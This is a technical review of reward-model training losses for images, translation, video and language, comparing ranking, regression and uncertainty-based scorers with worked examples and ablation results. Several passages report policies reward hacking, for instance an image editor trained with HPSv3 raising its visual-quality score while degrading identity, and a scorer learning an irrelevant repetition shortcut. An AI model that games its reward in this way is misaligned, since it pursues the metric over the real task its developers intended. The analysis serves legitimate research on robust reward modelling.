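
$$L_{\mathrm{rank}} = -\log \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(z)\big], \qquad z \sim N\big(\mu_w-\mu_l,\; u_w^2+u_l^2\big).$$

The loss comes from *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which derived it for language models, and *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), which used it for images. Ma and colleagues wanted to allow for annotators' inconsistent judgements, because an ordinary scorer treats every label as equally certain. But they had already removed much of that inconsistency by training only on pairs with more than 95% confidence among annotators, except in one subset.

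The table compares certain scores with scores that each have a standard deviation of 2.

| Mean gap | Certain: probability, loss | Uncertain: probability, loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88%, 0.13 | 73%, 0.32 |
| 0 | 50%, 0.69 | 50%, 0.69 |
| −2 | 12%, 2.13 | 27%, 1.29 |

Uncertainty raises the loss on a pair in the right order and lowers it on a pair in the wrong order. As Sun and colleagues point out, training therefore shrinks the standard deviations of correctly ordered pairs and widens those of misordered ones. This protects the scorer from wrong labels but also lets the model lower its loss on a difficult pair without correcting the order. For a tied pair, a standard deviation of 2 on each score cuts the size of the gradient on the score gap from 0.5 to 0.24, so uncertain scores that have collapsed to the same value separate about half as fast.

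It also constrains the scale of the scores less. A mean gap of 2 between these uncertain scores implies a 73% preference, the same as a gap of 1 between certain ones. The ranking loss is the same for both, although the first gives a policy twice the difference in reward.

Some researchers would leave the uncertainty out. *RewardUQ* (2026) makes the more common assumption that the sigmoid already accounts for noise in people's choices, so the underlying reward has a single value. Li and colleagues didn't compare their ranking loss with plain Bradley–Terry, so its benefit for TryOnReward is unknown.

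### Ratings and rated gaps

The score head outputs a probability $p(k)$ for each rating $k$ from 1 to 5. Cross-entropy trains it by taking minus the log of the probability it gives to the rating people chose. For a batch with one pair of images A and B, the third term works on the expected scores

$$\hat s = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p(k),$$

and on the error in their gap, divided by the width of the scale:

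$$e = \frac{(\hat s_A-\hat s_B)-(y_A-y_B)}{4}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{gap}} = \begin{cases}\tfrac12 e^2 & \text{if } |e|<1\\ |e|-\tfrac12 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is the Smooth L1 loss, which is squared for small errors and linear for large ones. On a five-point scale, the linear part applies only when the gap is wrong by more than 4 points, so the term is almost always score-gap regression. UTMOS has a similar gap loss, but with a tolerance for small errors.

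Li and colleagues motivate the rating terms with two pairs of images, one rated 5 and 4 and the other 5 and 1. Suppose the untrained score head gives each rating a probability of 20%, so every image has an expected score of 3. For the first pair, $e = -0.25$ and the gap loss is 0.03. For the second, $e = -1$ and the gap loss is 0.5. The gradient on the second gap is four times as large, as it should be, because the ratings differ by four times as much.

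Cross-entropy also distinguishes the two pairs, since it trains the model to give one image a 4 and the other a 1. But it ignores how far a wrong rating is from the right one. Suppose people rate an image 5, and the model puts 90% of its probability on one wrong rating and 2.5% on each of the others. Cross-entropy is 3.69 whether the wrong rating is 4 or 1. If people rate the other image in the pair 1 and the model puts 90% on that rating, the gap loss is 0.06 when the first image gets mostly a 4, but 0.5 when it gets mostly a 1, which makes the two expected scores equal.

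The full loss averages the three terms over the three qualities and adds an attention term, which rewards the model for looking at the relevant part of the image:

$$L = \frac13\sum_{d}\big(L_{\mathrm{rank}}^d + 0.1\,L_{\mathrm{score}}^d + 0.05\,L_{\mathrm{gap}}^d\big) + 0.05\,L_{\mathrm{attention}}.$$

With these weights, the gap term is weak compared with cross-entropy. When the score head gives every rating equal probability, cross-entropy pushes up the 5-rated image's output for "5" about 16 times as hard as the gap term does for a pair rated 5 and 1, and 64 times as hard for a pair rated 5 and 4. These ratios count each image's cross-entropy in full.

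The labels limit it further because Li and colleagues average six people's ratings of each quality of an image, then round to a whole number. Averages of 3.67 and 4.33 both become 4, so a real difference disappears. A smaller difference, between 3.33 and 3.67, becomes a full point. The preferences come from the same rounded ratings, so they add no new information, unlike the comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference.

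More importantly, Li and colleagues discard the score head after training and use the average of the three reward means as the final score. The gap term doesn't act on those means directly, so the ranking loss still treats pairs rated (5,4) and (5,1) alike, and the difference between their gaps can affect the final score only through the shared features.

One reason not to train an uncertain score on ratings is that squared error can shrink the predicted uncertainty. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) shows that squared error on scores drawn from a predicted distribution always pushes the distribution's standard deviation down, because the expected error is the squared error of the mean plus the variance. In the paper's experiments, the predicted uncertainty shrank to around 0.01. Applying the gap loss only to the means would avoid this.

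### What the ablation tests

One test set contains 9,844 pairs that show the garment laid flat, and the other contains 7,045 pairs that show it on another person. An ablation removed parts of the loss in turn. K-way accuracy measures how often the model puts a whole group of images in the correct order, here averaged over groups of two to six images.

| Training | Flat: pairwise | Flat: K-way | Worn: pairwise | Worn: K-way |
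|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 74.61 | 43.61 | 73.39 | 44.62 |
| Without the attention term | 74.10 | 41.91 | 71.72 | 40.01 |
| Without the attention and rating terms | 72.81 | 41.11 | 70.62 | 39.02 |

After the attention term is removed, removing both rating terms as well lowers pairwise accuracy by 1.29 and 1.10 points. Each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point from the choice of pairs, so the effect is probably real but small. The weakest version still beats Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model tested, by 8.3 points on flat garments and 3.3 on worn ones, so most of TryOnReward's advantage comes simply from training on this task.

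Removing the rating terms raised four of the six accuracies for single qualities, including identity on worn garments, which rose from 81.25% to 82.94%. Accuracy fell only for identity on flat garments and visual quality on worn ones. The rating terms therefore improved the overall ranking without consistently improving the ranking on any one quality.

The sizes of the gaps could explain this. Suppose image A beats image B on the garment by 5 to 4, B beats A on identity by 5 to 1, and both get 4 for visual quality. B is better overall, with an average of 4.33 against 3.33. A scorer that gives both wins the same gap would rate the images equal overall, even though it ranks them correctly on each criterion. If the ratings helped the shared features capture strength of preference, the benefit would appear in the overall score and not in the separate ones, which is what happened. This is only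 an inference, because Li and colleagues didn't report the gaps or the spread of the scores.

They also never removed the gap term by itself. Cross-entropy has at least twice the weight and a much stronger gradient early in training, so it may account for the whole improvement.

Training an image editor with TryOnReward as the reward model raised the editor's overall GPT-5 score from 3.51 to 3.65 on flat garments and from 3.05 to 3.56 on worn ones. Training it with HPSv3, which uses the same kind of ranking loss but no ratings, lowered the scores to 3.27 and 2.86. On worn garments, HPSv3 raised the visual quality score from 3.32 to 3.66 but lowered the identity score from 3.35 to 2.49, a clear case of reward hacking. However, HPSv3 learned to judge general images rather than garments, so the missing ratings may not be the cause. Training the editor with the version of TryOnReward that lacks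 rating terms would have shown whether they were.

### Features, scale and collapse

SMORM gives better evidence than TryOnReward that one head's labels can improve the features another head uses. Its comparison head outperformed a pair of separate models, and its rating head became much more reliable. TryOnReward's smaller gain is consistent with this, but its comparisons and ratings carry the same information, so each set of labels had less to add to the other.

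Neither design fixes the scale of the score that comes from comparisons. Suppose the comparison head's weights are so small that all its scores fall between 3.0 and 3.1. The rating loss can reach its minimum without increasing those weights. A second head can therefore help when scores collapse because the features are too similar, but it doesn't directly protect against compression in the last layer. Developers who need a fixed scale could use the rating head instead. TryOnReward discards that head's expected scores, although they run from 1 to 5 and take almost no computation.

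Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, solve the scale problem by applying the rating loss to the comparison score itself. Their model also predicts a mean and a standard deviation, but with a normal curve in place of the sigmoid:

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{u_i^2+u_j^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the scale at all.

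To fix this, Fang and colleagues label single answers as bad, normal or good, using two fixed thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 2 and 4, and an answer has an 84% chance of scoring above 2 and a 16% chance of scoring above 4. The first threshold is then one standard deviation below the mean and the second is one above, so the mean must be 3 and the standard deviation 1. They prove that two thresholds are always enough, and they train on the sum of the preference loss and the loss on these labels.

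With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and comparisons from the MultiPref dataset, the combined loss raised RewardBench accuracy from 71.7% with Bradley–Terry to between 78.4% and 82.1%. The same uncertain model reached only 73.2% without the threshold labels. The policy's performance stayed strong and stable throughout PPO with the combined loss, but soon declined because of reward hacking when the uncertain model was used without threshold labels.

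Those labels came from a Skywork reward model or from DeepSeek models acting as judges, so part of the gain may come from knowledge copied from stronger models. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the version with labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash did slightly worse than Bradley–Terry (58.2% against 59.3%) after training on MultiPref. The thresholds came from the distribution of the labelling model's scores, so the new scale is only as meaningful as that model's judgements.

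## Scorers that write out their judgement

All the scorers trained so far compute their score in an output layer. A generative scorer is a language model that writes an assessment of the item and then a score as text, such as "Score: 65".

Developers cannot apply a regression or contrastive loss directly to a written score. These losses need a slope that links small changes in the model's weights to small changes in the score. A written score has no such slope, because the model samples each word from its predicted probabilities and a program then reads the number out of the text. Developers therefore turn the loss into a reward. The model writes several assessments, a program compares the stated scores with human labels, and reinforcement learning trains the scorer, which is now the policy, to make texts with higher rewards more probable. The reward can still have the usual two parts, one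 for putting two items in the right order and one for coming close to the human scores.

Unlike a squared-error loss, a reward can't separate the scores of a fully collapsed scorer. If the scorer writes 3 for both items every time, all its samples get the same reward, so nothing pushes the scores apart.

### Remedy-R: order first, then accuracy

*Remedy-R* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) trains a generative scorer for machine translation on about 60,000 pairs of English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations rated by professional translators. The model takes the source text and two translations, writes an assessment of each translation's accuracy, fluency and completeness, and gives each a score from 0 to 100. It is prompted to judge the two independently so that it can later score a single translation.

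The ranking reward is 1 if the two scores are in the same order as the human ones and 0 otherwise, including when the model gives a tie. The second part, called reward shaping, depends on each score's error $e$:

$$\rho(e) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{e^2}{2c} & \text{if } |e| \le c\\[4pt] |e| - \dfrac{c}{2} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \psi = \frac12\left(\frac{\rho(e_A)}{c}+\frac{\rho(e_B)}{c}\right),$$

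with $c = 5$. Small errors cost little, and large ones cost in proportion to their size. The full reward is

$$r = r_{\mathrm{rank}}\,(1-\beta\psi).$$

Suppose people rated two translations 90 and 60. The table uses $\beta = 0.05$ for illustration, because Tan and colleagues don't report their value.

| Predicted scores | Ranking reward | $\psi$ | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 and 63 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
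| 76 and 74 | 1 | 2.30 | 0.89 |
| 76 and 46 | 1 | 2.30 | 0.89 |
| 74 and 76 | 0 | 2.70 | 0 |

The first two predictions earn the same ranking reward, but shaping gives a higher reward to the one that separates the translations properly. Neither shaping nor pointwise squared error distinguishes the second prediction from the third, which has exactly the right gap but scores that are all 14 points too low.

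Because the two parts are multiplied, accuracy counts only when the order is right. If people rated two translations 61 and 60 and the model gives 60 and 61, the reward is zero, even though each score is off by only one point. If the model misorders a pair in every sample, the human scores provide no training signal for that pair. The ranking reward is also the same in every sample when the model always orders a pair correctly, so only shaping has an effect there.

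The choice of $\beta$ matters more than the paper suggests. $\psi$ exceeds 1 once both scores are off by more than 7.5 points, although Tan and colleagues describe it as lying roughly between 0 and 1. They motivate shaping with the example of a model that gives scores of 100 and 99 to two translations rated 100 and 0. In that example $\psi$ is 9.65, so with any $\beta$ above 0.104 the correctly ordered pair would earn a lower reward than a misordered one. $\beta$ would have to stay below about 0.05 to rule this out for all possible scores.

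In the ablation, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the ranking reward alone ordered 87.6% of pairs of translation systems correctly on the WMT22 benchmark. With shaping, it ordered 89.1% correctly, and its accuracy on single passages rose from 52.7% to 54.8%. These gains are plausible but small. The 14-billion-parameter model, also trained with shaping, scored 88.7% on systems, lower than the 7-billion-parameter model, so a difference of about a point may be noise.

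The gain on single passages may also come from finer scores rather than better judgement. Tan and colleagues note that the measure used for single passages tends to favour continuous scores. Generative scorers write round numbers. On another benchmark, WMT23, averaging six assessments of each translation raised the 7B model's accuracy on single passages from 49.9% to 53.6%, while its accuracy on systems stayed at 93.7%. Tan and colleagues don't report how widely the scores spread with and without shaping, and they didn't train a model on score accuracy alone.

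Writing out the judgement hasn't made the scorer more accurate than an ordinary one. ReMedy, an earlier 9-billion-parameter scorer trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, reached 58.9% on single passages on WMT22, against 56.0% for the best Remedy-R model. Remedy-R does better on strange inputs. It gave empty translations between 0 and 1 out of 100, while the regression-trained scorer XCOMET gave them 74. But this robustness depends on model size, since the smallest Remedy-R model gave 77 to translations that only copied the source text.

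### PreResQ-R1: do score-only rewards collapse?

Researchers in image quality had already tried each part of the reward separately. Q-Insight rewards a written score if it falls within a set distance of the mean opinion score. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *VisualQuality-R1*, reward only order. Their model writes six scores for each image. For each score $q$ of image A, they compute the probability that A beats image B:

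$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{q-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\mu_B$ is the average of B's six scores and $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations of the two sets. If people rated A higher, the reward is $\sqrt{p}$.

This reward doesn't depend on the size of the gap between human ratings. If the model gives image A a 3.2 and its scores for image B average 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for each image, the reward is 0.999 whether people rated the images 5 and 1 or 3.2 and 3.0. With standard deviations of 0.5, the reward is only 0.78. A model can therefore earn nearly the full reward with compressed scores, as long as it gives them consistently.

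Feng, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *PreResQ-R1*, argue that both designs are flawed. In their view, rewarding scores alone tends to make the distribution of scores collapse, while rewarding order alone misses how large the differences are. Their model rates five aspects of an image, such as sharpness and colour saturation, and averages them. Its reward combines three parts:

- The response reward is highest when the scores in different samples for the same image agree.
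- The pair reward depends on the order of two images and on the accuracy of their scores.
- The triplet reward is 1 if three images are all in the right order and 0.3 otherwise.

The pair reward is the one that joins ranking to regression. For two images with ratings $y_1$ and $y_2$, it uses

$$M = \frac{|y_1-y_2|}{|y_1-y_2|+|s_1-y_1|+|s_2-y_2|},$$

which is 1 for perfect scores and falls as the errors grow. The reward is $e^{M/2}$ if the order is right and $e^{-(1+M)/2}$ if it is wrong. For images rated 4 and 2, it comes out as follows.

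| Predicted scores | $M$ | Pair reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| 3.1 and 2.9 | 0.53 | 1.30 |
| 2.9 and 3.1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.25 | 0.54 |

The first two rows show the intended effect, since compressed scores in the right order earn less than accurate ones. The last two show a flaw in the printed formula. When a pair is in the wrong order, larger errors earn more, so a complete reversal earns more than a narrow one. If every sample misorders a pair, this part of the reward pushes the scores further in the wrong direction.

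The main ablation trains the model with different combinations of the three rewards. The table gives each version's rank and linear correlations with human ratings, averaged over five datasets.

| Rewards | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Pair | 0.802 |
| Triplet | 0.809 |
| Response and pair | 0.839 |
| Response and triplet | 0.847 |
| All three | 0.865 |

These results don't test the claim about score-only rewards, because none of the models used one. They also give little support to the claim about order. The triplet reward uses only order, yet it did slightly better than the pair reward, both alone and combined with the response reward. Adding the pair reward to the other two raised the correlation by 0.017, but the pair reward also contains an order term, so the gain may not come from the size of the differences.

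The response reward helped most, although it uses no human ratings and a scorer that always wrote 3 would receive it in full. In a second ablation, using it alone raised rank correlation only from 0.708 to 0.721, but adding it to the pair and triplet rewards raised the correlation from 0.754 to 0.811. It probably helps mainly by reducing random variation between samples.

Feng and colleagues show that their model's errors cluster more tightly around zero than those of VisualQuality-R1, as expected if an order-only reward only loosely constrains the scale of the scores. But the two models also differ in their prompts, their five separate ratings and the response reward. Feng and colleagues do not report the spread of the scores across images, which would show whether they had collapsed.

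Other results count against a general collapse. When Wu and colleagues trained their model and Q-Insight on the same images, rank correlation over eight other datasets averaged 0.777 for the order-only reward and 0.766 for the score reward. Linear correlation, which unlike rank correlation depends on the relative sizes of gaps between scores, was 0.814 and 0.803. The order-only reward had a clearer advantage when the training data combined two datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.791 against 0.759, perhaps because ratings from different datasets don't share a scale.

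Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide an independent check in *Of Chains and Gains*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with each reward separately. On test images from the training dataset, KADID-10k, rank correlation rose from 0.601 before training to 0.893 with the score reward and 0.931 with the ranking reward. On a second dataset, KonIQ-10k, the two models reached 0.818 and 0.825. A correlation can't rule out compression, but a scorer that could no longer tell images apart couldn't reach 0.89.

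### Does the score depend on the written judgement?

The rewards depend only on the score, so the model doesn't have to base it on its written assessment. Li and colleagues tested whether it does by replacing each assessment with one the same model had written for a different image, then asking for a score. Before training, the 7B model mostly followed the text, and the correlation between its scores and the ratings of the images it was shown fell from 0.601 to 0.053. After training on KADID-10k, it had learned to score largely from the image, and the correlation fell only from 0.893 to 0.809 with the score reward and from 0.931 to 0.920 with the ranking reward. A 32B model trained with the score reward still relied heavily on the text, and its correlation fell from 0.819 to 0.393.

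The written assessments improved, since giving them to the untrained 7B model raised its correlation to between 0.86 and 0.88. However, they weren't necessary for the trained model's own score.

A score reward can also teach shortcuts. In another experiment, the prompt contained an irrelevant sentence, repeated eight times for most of the highly rated images and once for most of the poorly rated ones. The trained model's correlation was 0.891 when the test images followed this pattern and 0.594 when they reversed it. A model trained with randomly assigned repetitions stayed above 0.82 in both cases. Li and colleagues didn't repeat the test with a ranking reward, but the number of repetitions predicts order as well as score, so a ranking reward would probably teach the same shortcut.

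### IRPM: when scores keep spreading

The opposite failure appears in *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which trains a generative reward model on comparisons alone, using about 21,000 pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference. The model critiques one response at a time and scores it from 0 to 10. For each pair, it writes four assessments of the preferred response and four of the rejected one.

One version of the reward carries the Bradley–Terry model over directly. A score $s$ for the preferred response earns

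$$r = \frac14\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sigma(s-s_j),$$

where the $s_j$ are the four scores of the rejected response. This is the average probability that the preferred response wins, so it grows with the size of the gap. Training with it broke down. The variance of the scores kept rising until the optimisation became unstable, and this was the only one of five rewards that failed to improve on the untrained model.

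Song and colleagues blame the combination of this reward with GRPO, which divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. Suppose the preferred response gets scores of 7, 7.5, 8 and 8.5, and the rejected one gets 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5, so every score already ranks the pair correctly. The four rewards for the preferred response are 0.89, 0.93, 0.96 and 0.97, but after normalisation they become −1.51, −0.24, 0.60 and 1.14. Training therefore makes the 8.5 more probable and the 7 less probable, as strongly as if the 7 had ranked the pair wrongly.

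Wider gaps don't weaken this push. If the rejected scores were 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the rewards would differ by less than 0.005, yet the normalised values would still run from −1.53 to 1.11. In an ordinary Bradley–Terry scorer, the push weakens as the gaps widen, but normalisation prevents this. Scalar reward models can also spread their scores too far, but without this amplification.

The most successful version, IRPM-Mean, uses a yes-or-no test:

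$$r = \begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } s > \bar{s}_{\mathrm{rejected}}+\delta\\ -1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with the mirror image for the rejected response. With $\delta = 0$, the scores in the example only need to exceed 4.75. All four earn +1, their differences from the group mean are zero, and the pair has no further effect on training.

Such hard tests are stable partly because their reward reaches its maximum, whereas the sigmoid reward keeps rising slightly as the gap widens. Song and colleagues instead credit the bounded reward, but the sigmoid reward is also bounded, at 1. Comparing each score with an average also helps. A version that compared each score with every opposing score separately was stable but had the second-highest variance.

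A yes-or-no test on order discards the strength of the preference. Song and colleagues restore it with a margin $\delta$, which they set to the annotated strength minus 2. They had already removed the weak preferences, so $\delta$ is 0 for "better" and 1 for "much better". Suppose the preferred response now gets scores of 5, 5.5, 6 and 6.5, and the rejected response averages 4.75. All four scores pass if the pair is labelled "better", but the threshold for "much better" is 5.75, so only 6 and 6.5 pass, and training raises the scores until the rest do too. Unlike a margin inside the Bradley–Terry loss, this one stops having an effect once the scores clear it. However, it sets only a minimum gap, so nothing narrows a gap that is too wide. A term that rewards closeness to human ratings, as in Remedy-R, could do that, but this dataset has no ratings.

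With an 8-billion-parameter model, the adaptive margin raised average accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench from 72.9% to 74.0%. Most of that came from JudgeBench, where the 1.7-point gain is about six of its 350 pairs. There is stronger evidence that the margin made training smoother, because response length and drift from the starting model both fluctuated less. Leaving out the weak preferences raised accuracy more, by 2.2 points.

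Song and colleagues also trained ordinary scorers on the same filtered data with a 32-billion-parameter model. On the same two benchmarks, the scorer trained with squared error averaged 68.9%, the one trained with Bradley–Terry loss averaged 71.6%, and IRPM-Mean averaged 77.1%. The untrained model averaged 72.9% when asked to write a critique and a score, so about a quarter of IRPM's lead over Bradley–Terry existed before training.

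Written scores still cluster, and the 32B model gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of test pairs. Averaging eight assessments cut the ties to 0.47% and raised accuracy over four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4%. A tie counted as half right, so breaking every tie correctly would have added about 4 points at most. Averaging must therefore also have corrected some pairs that a single assessment put in the wrong order.

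## Scores that cluster or spread too far under a contrastive loss

In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that video scorers trained on comparisons gave scores that clustered on a few values, even though they had a numerical output. Such clustering would be unsurprising in a scorer that writes round numbers. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that generative reward models typically give only yes-or-no verdicts or coarse ratings, whereas an output layer can return any number.

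Lian and colleagues had annotators watch one video at a time and mark it pass or fail for physical plausibility, deformed subjects and match to the text prompt. Five annotators who also compared videos agreed on 77% of single videos but only 55% of comparisons. The team then paired videos that passed with videos that failed, often from different prompts, and trained the scorer on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

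These pass/fail labels help to explain the clustering. When the two labels in a pair are independent, as with clicks on unrelated ads, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the score gap equals the difference in log-odds of passing. Separating two videos that are equally likely to pass therefore doesn't lower the loss, so a confident scorer whose scores form two clusters could have a very low loss.

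### Reading a score out of the network

Lian and colleagues compare three common ways of getting a score from a vision-language model:

- A small layer turns the network's internal state at the last token into a score.
- Developers add a special token to the input, and a small layer reads the score from the state at that token.
- A prompt asks whether the video meets the criterion, and the score is the strength of the network's prediction of "yes". *RewardDance* (2025) uses this method, on the grounds that a separate scoring layer doesn't fit a network trained to predict the next token.

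All three use only the end of the network. The replacement, hierarchical progressive query attention (HPQA), also uses earlier layers, which may hold more detail about visual flaws. It starts with a learned vector called a query. An attention step compares the query with every token's state in one layer and averages the states, giving more weight to those that match. Each result becomes the query for the next chosen layer. A second query does the same for the last layer alone, and a small layer turns the sum of the two results into the score.

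The table gives pairwise accuracy, first on new videos like those in the training set and then on videos from other generators, such as Veo 3. Asterisks mark scorers whose scores clustered.

| Readout | Physical quality: familiar / other generators | Prompt match: familiar / other generators |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 74.7 / 78.7 | 72.4* / 31.9* |
| "Yes" token | 75.4 / 78.5 | 71.6* / 31.4* |
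| Special token | 75.9 / 73.6 | 76.3 / 58.4 |
| HPQA | 78.5 / 80.1 | 79.0 / 60.3 |

An accuracy of 32% is far below chance because ties count as errors. If the last-token scorer ordered its untied pairs as well as HPQA did, it must have tied about 47% of the pairs from other generators. It got 72% of the familiar pairs right, so it can't have tied more than 28% of them. The clustering was therefore much worse on unfamiliar videos.

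Lian and colleagues attribute the clustering to the readouts, but the evidence is mixed. The special token also reads only the last layer, yet its scores didn't cluster. The "yes" readout's scores didn't cluster when the base model was Qwen2-VL, and it reached 55.3% on prompt match for other generators, about a point below HPQA. With Qwen2.5-VL, its scores clustered on both tasks, and those for physical quality were also in the wrong order, averaging 1.52 lower for passing videos from other generators than for failing ones.

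Rounding may have contributed. Lian and colleagues trained in a low-precision number format that can represent only multiples of 1/32 between 4 and 8. If a scorer's outputs are already close together, rounding can turn near-ties into exact ties. A histogram of the scores at higher precision would show whether this happened.

### Pulling good videos together

The second change in SoliReward deliberately reduces the spread of scores. Pass–fail pairs never compare two passing videos, so the loss doesn't directly limit the gap between their scores. One passing video may score far above other passing videos because of some incidental feature, which makes reward hacking more likely.

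To prevent this, Lian and colleagues added 150,000 pairs of passing videos to 350,000 pass–fail pairs. The loss on a tied pair is

$$L_{\mathrm{tie}} = -\tfrac12\log\sigma(d)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-d),$$

the average Bradley–Terry loss if judges split evenly between the two videos. For two passing videos with scores of 5 and 3, the gap is 2 and the loss is 1.127. The loss has a pull of −0.38 on the gap, so training brings the scores together. At a gap of 0, the loss reaches its minimum of 0.693 and the pull is zero.

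For a small gap $d$, the loss exceeds its minimum by about $d^2/8$, which is score-gap regression with a rated gap of zero. SoliReward's loss therefore combines a contrastive term for pass–fail pairs with something close to a regression term for pairs of passes.

The benefit appears when GRPO normalises the rewards. Suppose the policy makes eight videos, four good and four bad. The bad ones score 0, and the good ones score 6, 3, 3 and 3. After normalisation, the good videos get 1.98, 0.54, 0.54 and 0.54, so training reinforces the first almost four times as strongly as the others. If all four good videos had the same score, each would get 1 and each bad video −1, so the update would depend only on the difference between good and bad.

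Lian and colleagues tested the scorers by training HunyuanVideo, a video generator, with a version of GRPO. They judged the results by human fidelity, a benchmark for whether people in the videos look right and stay consistent, and by a motion score from VideoAlign, another reward model.

| Scorer's loss | Pairwise accuracy | Human fidelity | Motion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator before training | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
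| Bradley–Terry | 77.6 | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Ties among passes and among fails | 77.8 | 0.870 | 0.069 |
| Ties among passes only | 78.3 | 0.900 | 0.330 |

Tying the passing videos barely changed accuracy but roughly doubled the gain in human fidelity. Most of the extra gain came from the stability of each person's identity, which rose from 0.786 to 0.860, while anatomy stayed the same. The tie term also raised fidelity with the "yes" readout, from 0.867 to 0.886. Lian and colleagues don't report repeat runs, but fidelity improved with both readouts, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

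The third row uses a version of the Bradley–Terry model that gives wins, ties and losses separate probabilities. *Reward Lightning* (2026), another video method, adopts it because the plain loss often leaves sizeable gaps between the scores of tied items. Lian and colleagues attribute the third row's weaker results to the ties among failing videos, since one deformed body can be much worse than another. Their objection is sensible, but the comparison can't confirm it because both the formula and the data changed.

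Passing videos can differ in quality too. Suppose videos of one kind pass 90% of the time and videos of another kind 60%. Training on pass–fail pairs alone gives a score gap of $\log 6$, or 1.79, between the two kinds. If training also includes every pair in which both videos pass, the gap that minimizes the loss falls to 0.65. The tie term therefore narrows some real differences. Lian and colleagues recommend it only where two passing videos are equal in quality or differ negligibly.

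### Adding cross-entropy

RewardDance adds a cross-entropy loss on each item to the Bradley–Terry loss. When the labels are pass or fail, cross-entropy serves as the pointwise regression loss, as it does for clicks. Lian and colleagues tested adding it to their own loss, which includes a tie term.

| Scorer's loss | Pairwise accuracy | Average gap, pass minus fail | Human fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
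| Bradley–Terry with tied passes | 78.5 | 3.72 | 0.900 |
| The same plus cross-entropy | 78.3 | 2.97 | 0.883 |
| Cross-entropy only | 76.0 | 1.75 | – |

Accuracy barely changed, but the gap shrank by a fifth, and the generator trained with the scorer did worse, with its motion score falling from 0.330 to 0.115. Lian and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy pushes scores towards two points, one for passes and one for fails, and so hides finer differences. They conclude that a reward model needs a large gap as well as high accuracy.

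The smaller gap alone can't explain the result, because GRPO's normalisation cancels any uniform shrinkage. Cross-entropy must have changed the relative spacing of the scores or made them noisier, and the average gap doesn't measure either of these effects.

It is also odd that the gap shrank at all, because cross-entropy and the plain Bradley–Terry loss have the same target gap when pass–fail labels are independent. The likely explanation is a "reward margin" of 3.0 that appears in the training settings but not in the printed loss. If one kind of video wins 80% of its pass–fail pairs against another kind, both losses have a target gap of 1.39. But if the code subtracts a margin of 3 from the predicted gap, as Meta did with a smaller margin for Llama 2, the Bradley–Terry target rises to about 4.1. Cross-entropy would then pull the gap back towards the calibrated value of 1.39. The experiment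 may therefore have tested cross-entropy against a contrastive loss with an inflated target rather than the ordinary one.

### Spread that comes from the features

Researchers working on language reward models have worried more about scores spreading too far than about scores clustering. The plain Bradley–Terry loss keeps widening gaps that are already correct, and a similar reward in Song and colleagues' generative scorer made the variance grow until training broke down. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines where the extra spread comes from in an ordinary scorer.

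Hong and colleagues found that the length of the last layer's weights stayed within about 2% of its starting value of 1, so the gaps grew because the features changed. The distance between the features of preferred and rejected answers grew throughout training and became more uneven, with a long tail of very distant pairs. Hong and colleagues argue that this makes scorers unreliable on unfamiliar answers.

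Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty on the average score in a batch of $B$ pairs:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{BT}} + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}(s_{w,i}+s_{l,i})\right)^2.$$

The penalty controls only the overall level of the scores, so it doesn't restrain extreme scores, although Hong and colleagues say it does. Scores of 10 and −10 average zero and incur no penalty, just like scores of 1 and −1. The penalty also controls the overall level more loosely than the one Eisenstein and colleagues applied to each pair.

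The gradient printed in the paper belongs to a different penalty, half the sum of squared scores divided by $B$, which would limit spread. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the score gap for a pair that people always rank the same way would settle at about 3.9 instead of growing forever. Perhaps the code uses this version, or perhaps fixing the level helps for a reason outside the analysis.

Hong and colleagues trained scorers to imitate ArmoRM, a public reward model that stood in for human judgement. They tested the scorers on new prompts, on answers from language models absent from the training data, and on both together. The regularised scorers agreed best with ArmoRM in every test. With plain Bradley–Terry, Kendall's correlation with ArmoRM was 0.705 on new prompts with answers from familiar models, and 0.587 when the models were new too.

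Hong and colleagues also tried adding cross-entropy on each answer to the Bradley–Terry loss, labelling every preferred answer good and every rejected one bad. This was consistently less accurate than Bradley–Terry alone. They attribute the result to wider spread in the features, whereas Lian and colleagues attribute the failure of a similar combined loss to narrower score gaps. A simpler explanation for the language result is that the labels are crude, which could also explain Skywork's poor result from cross-entropy on each response.

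On RM-Bench, the regulariser raised accuracy on one kind of pair and lowered it on another. Hard pairs combine a plain correct answer with a wrong answer in a more elaborate style, while in easy pairs the correct answer is the more elaborate one.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
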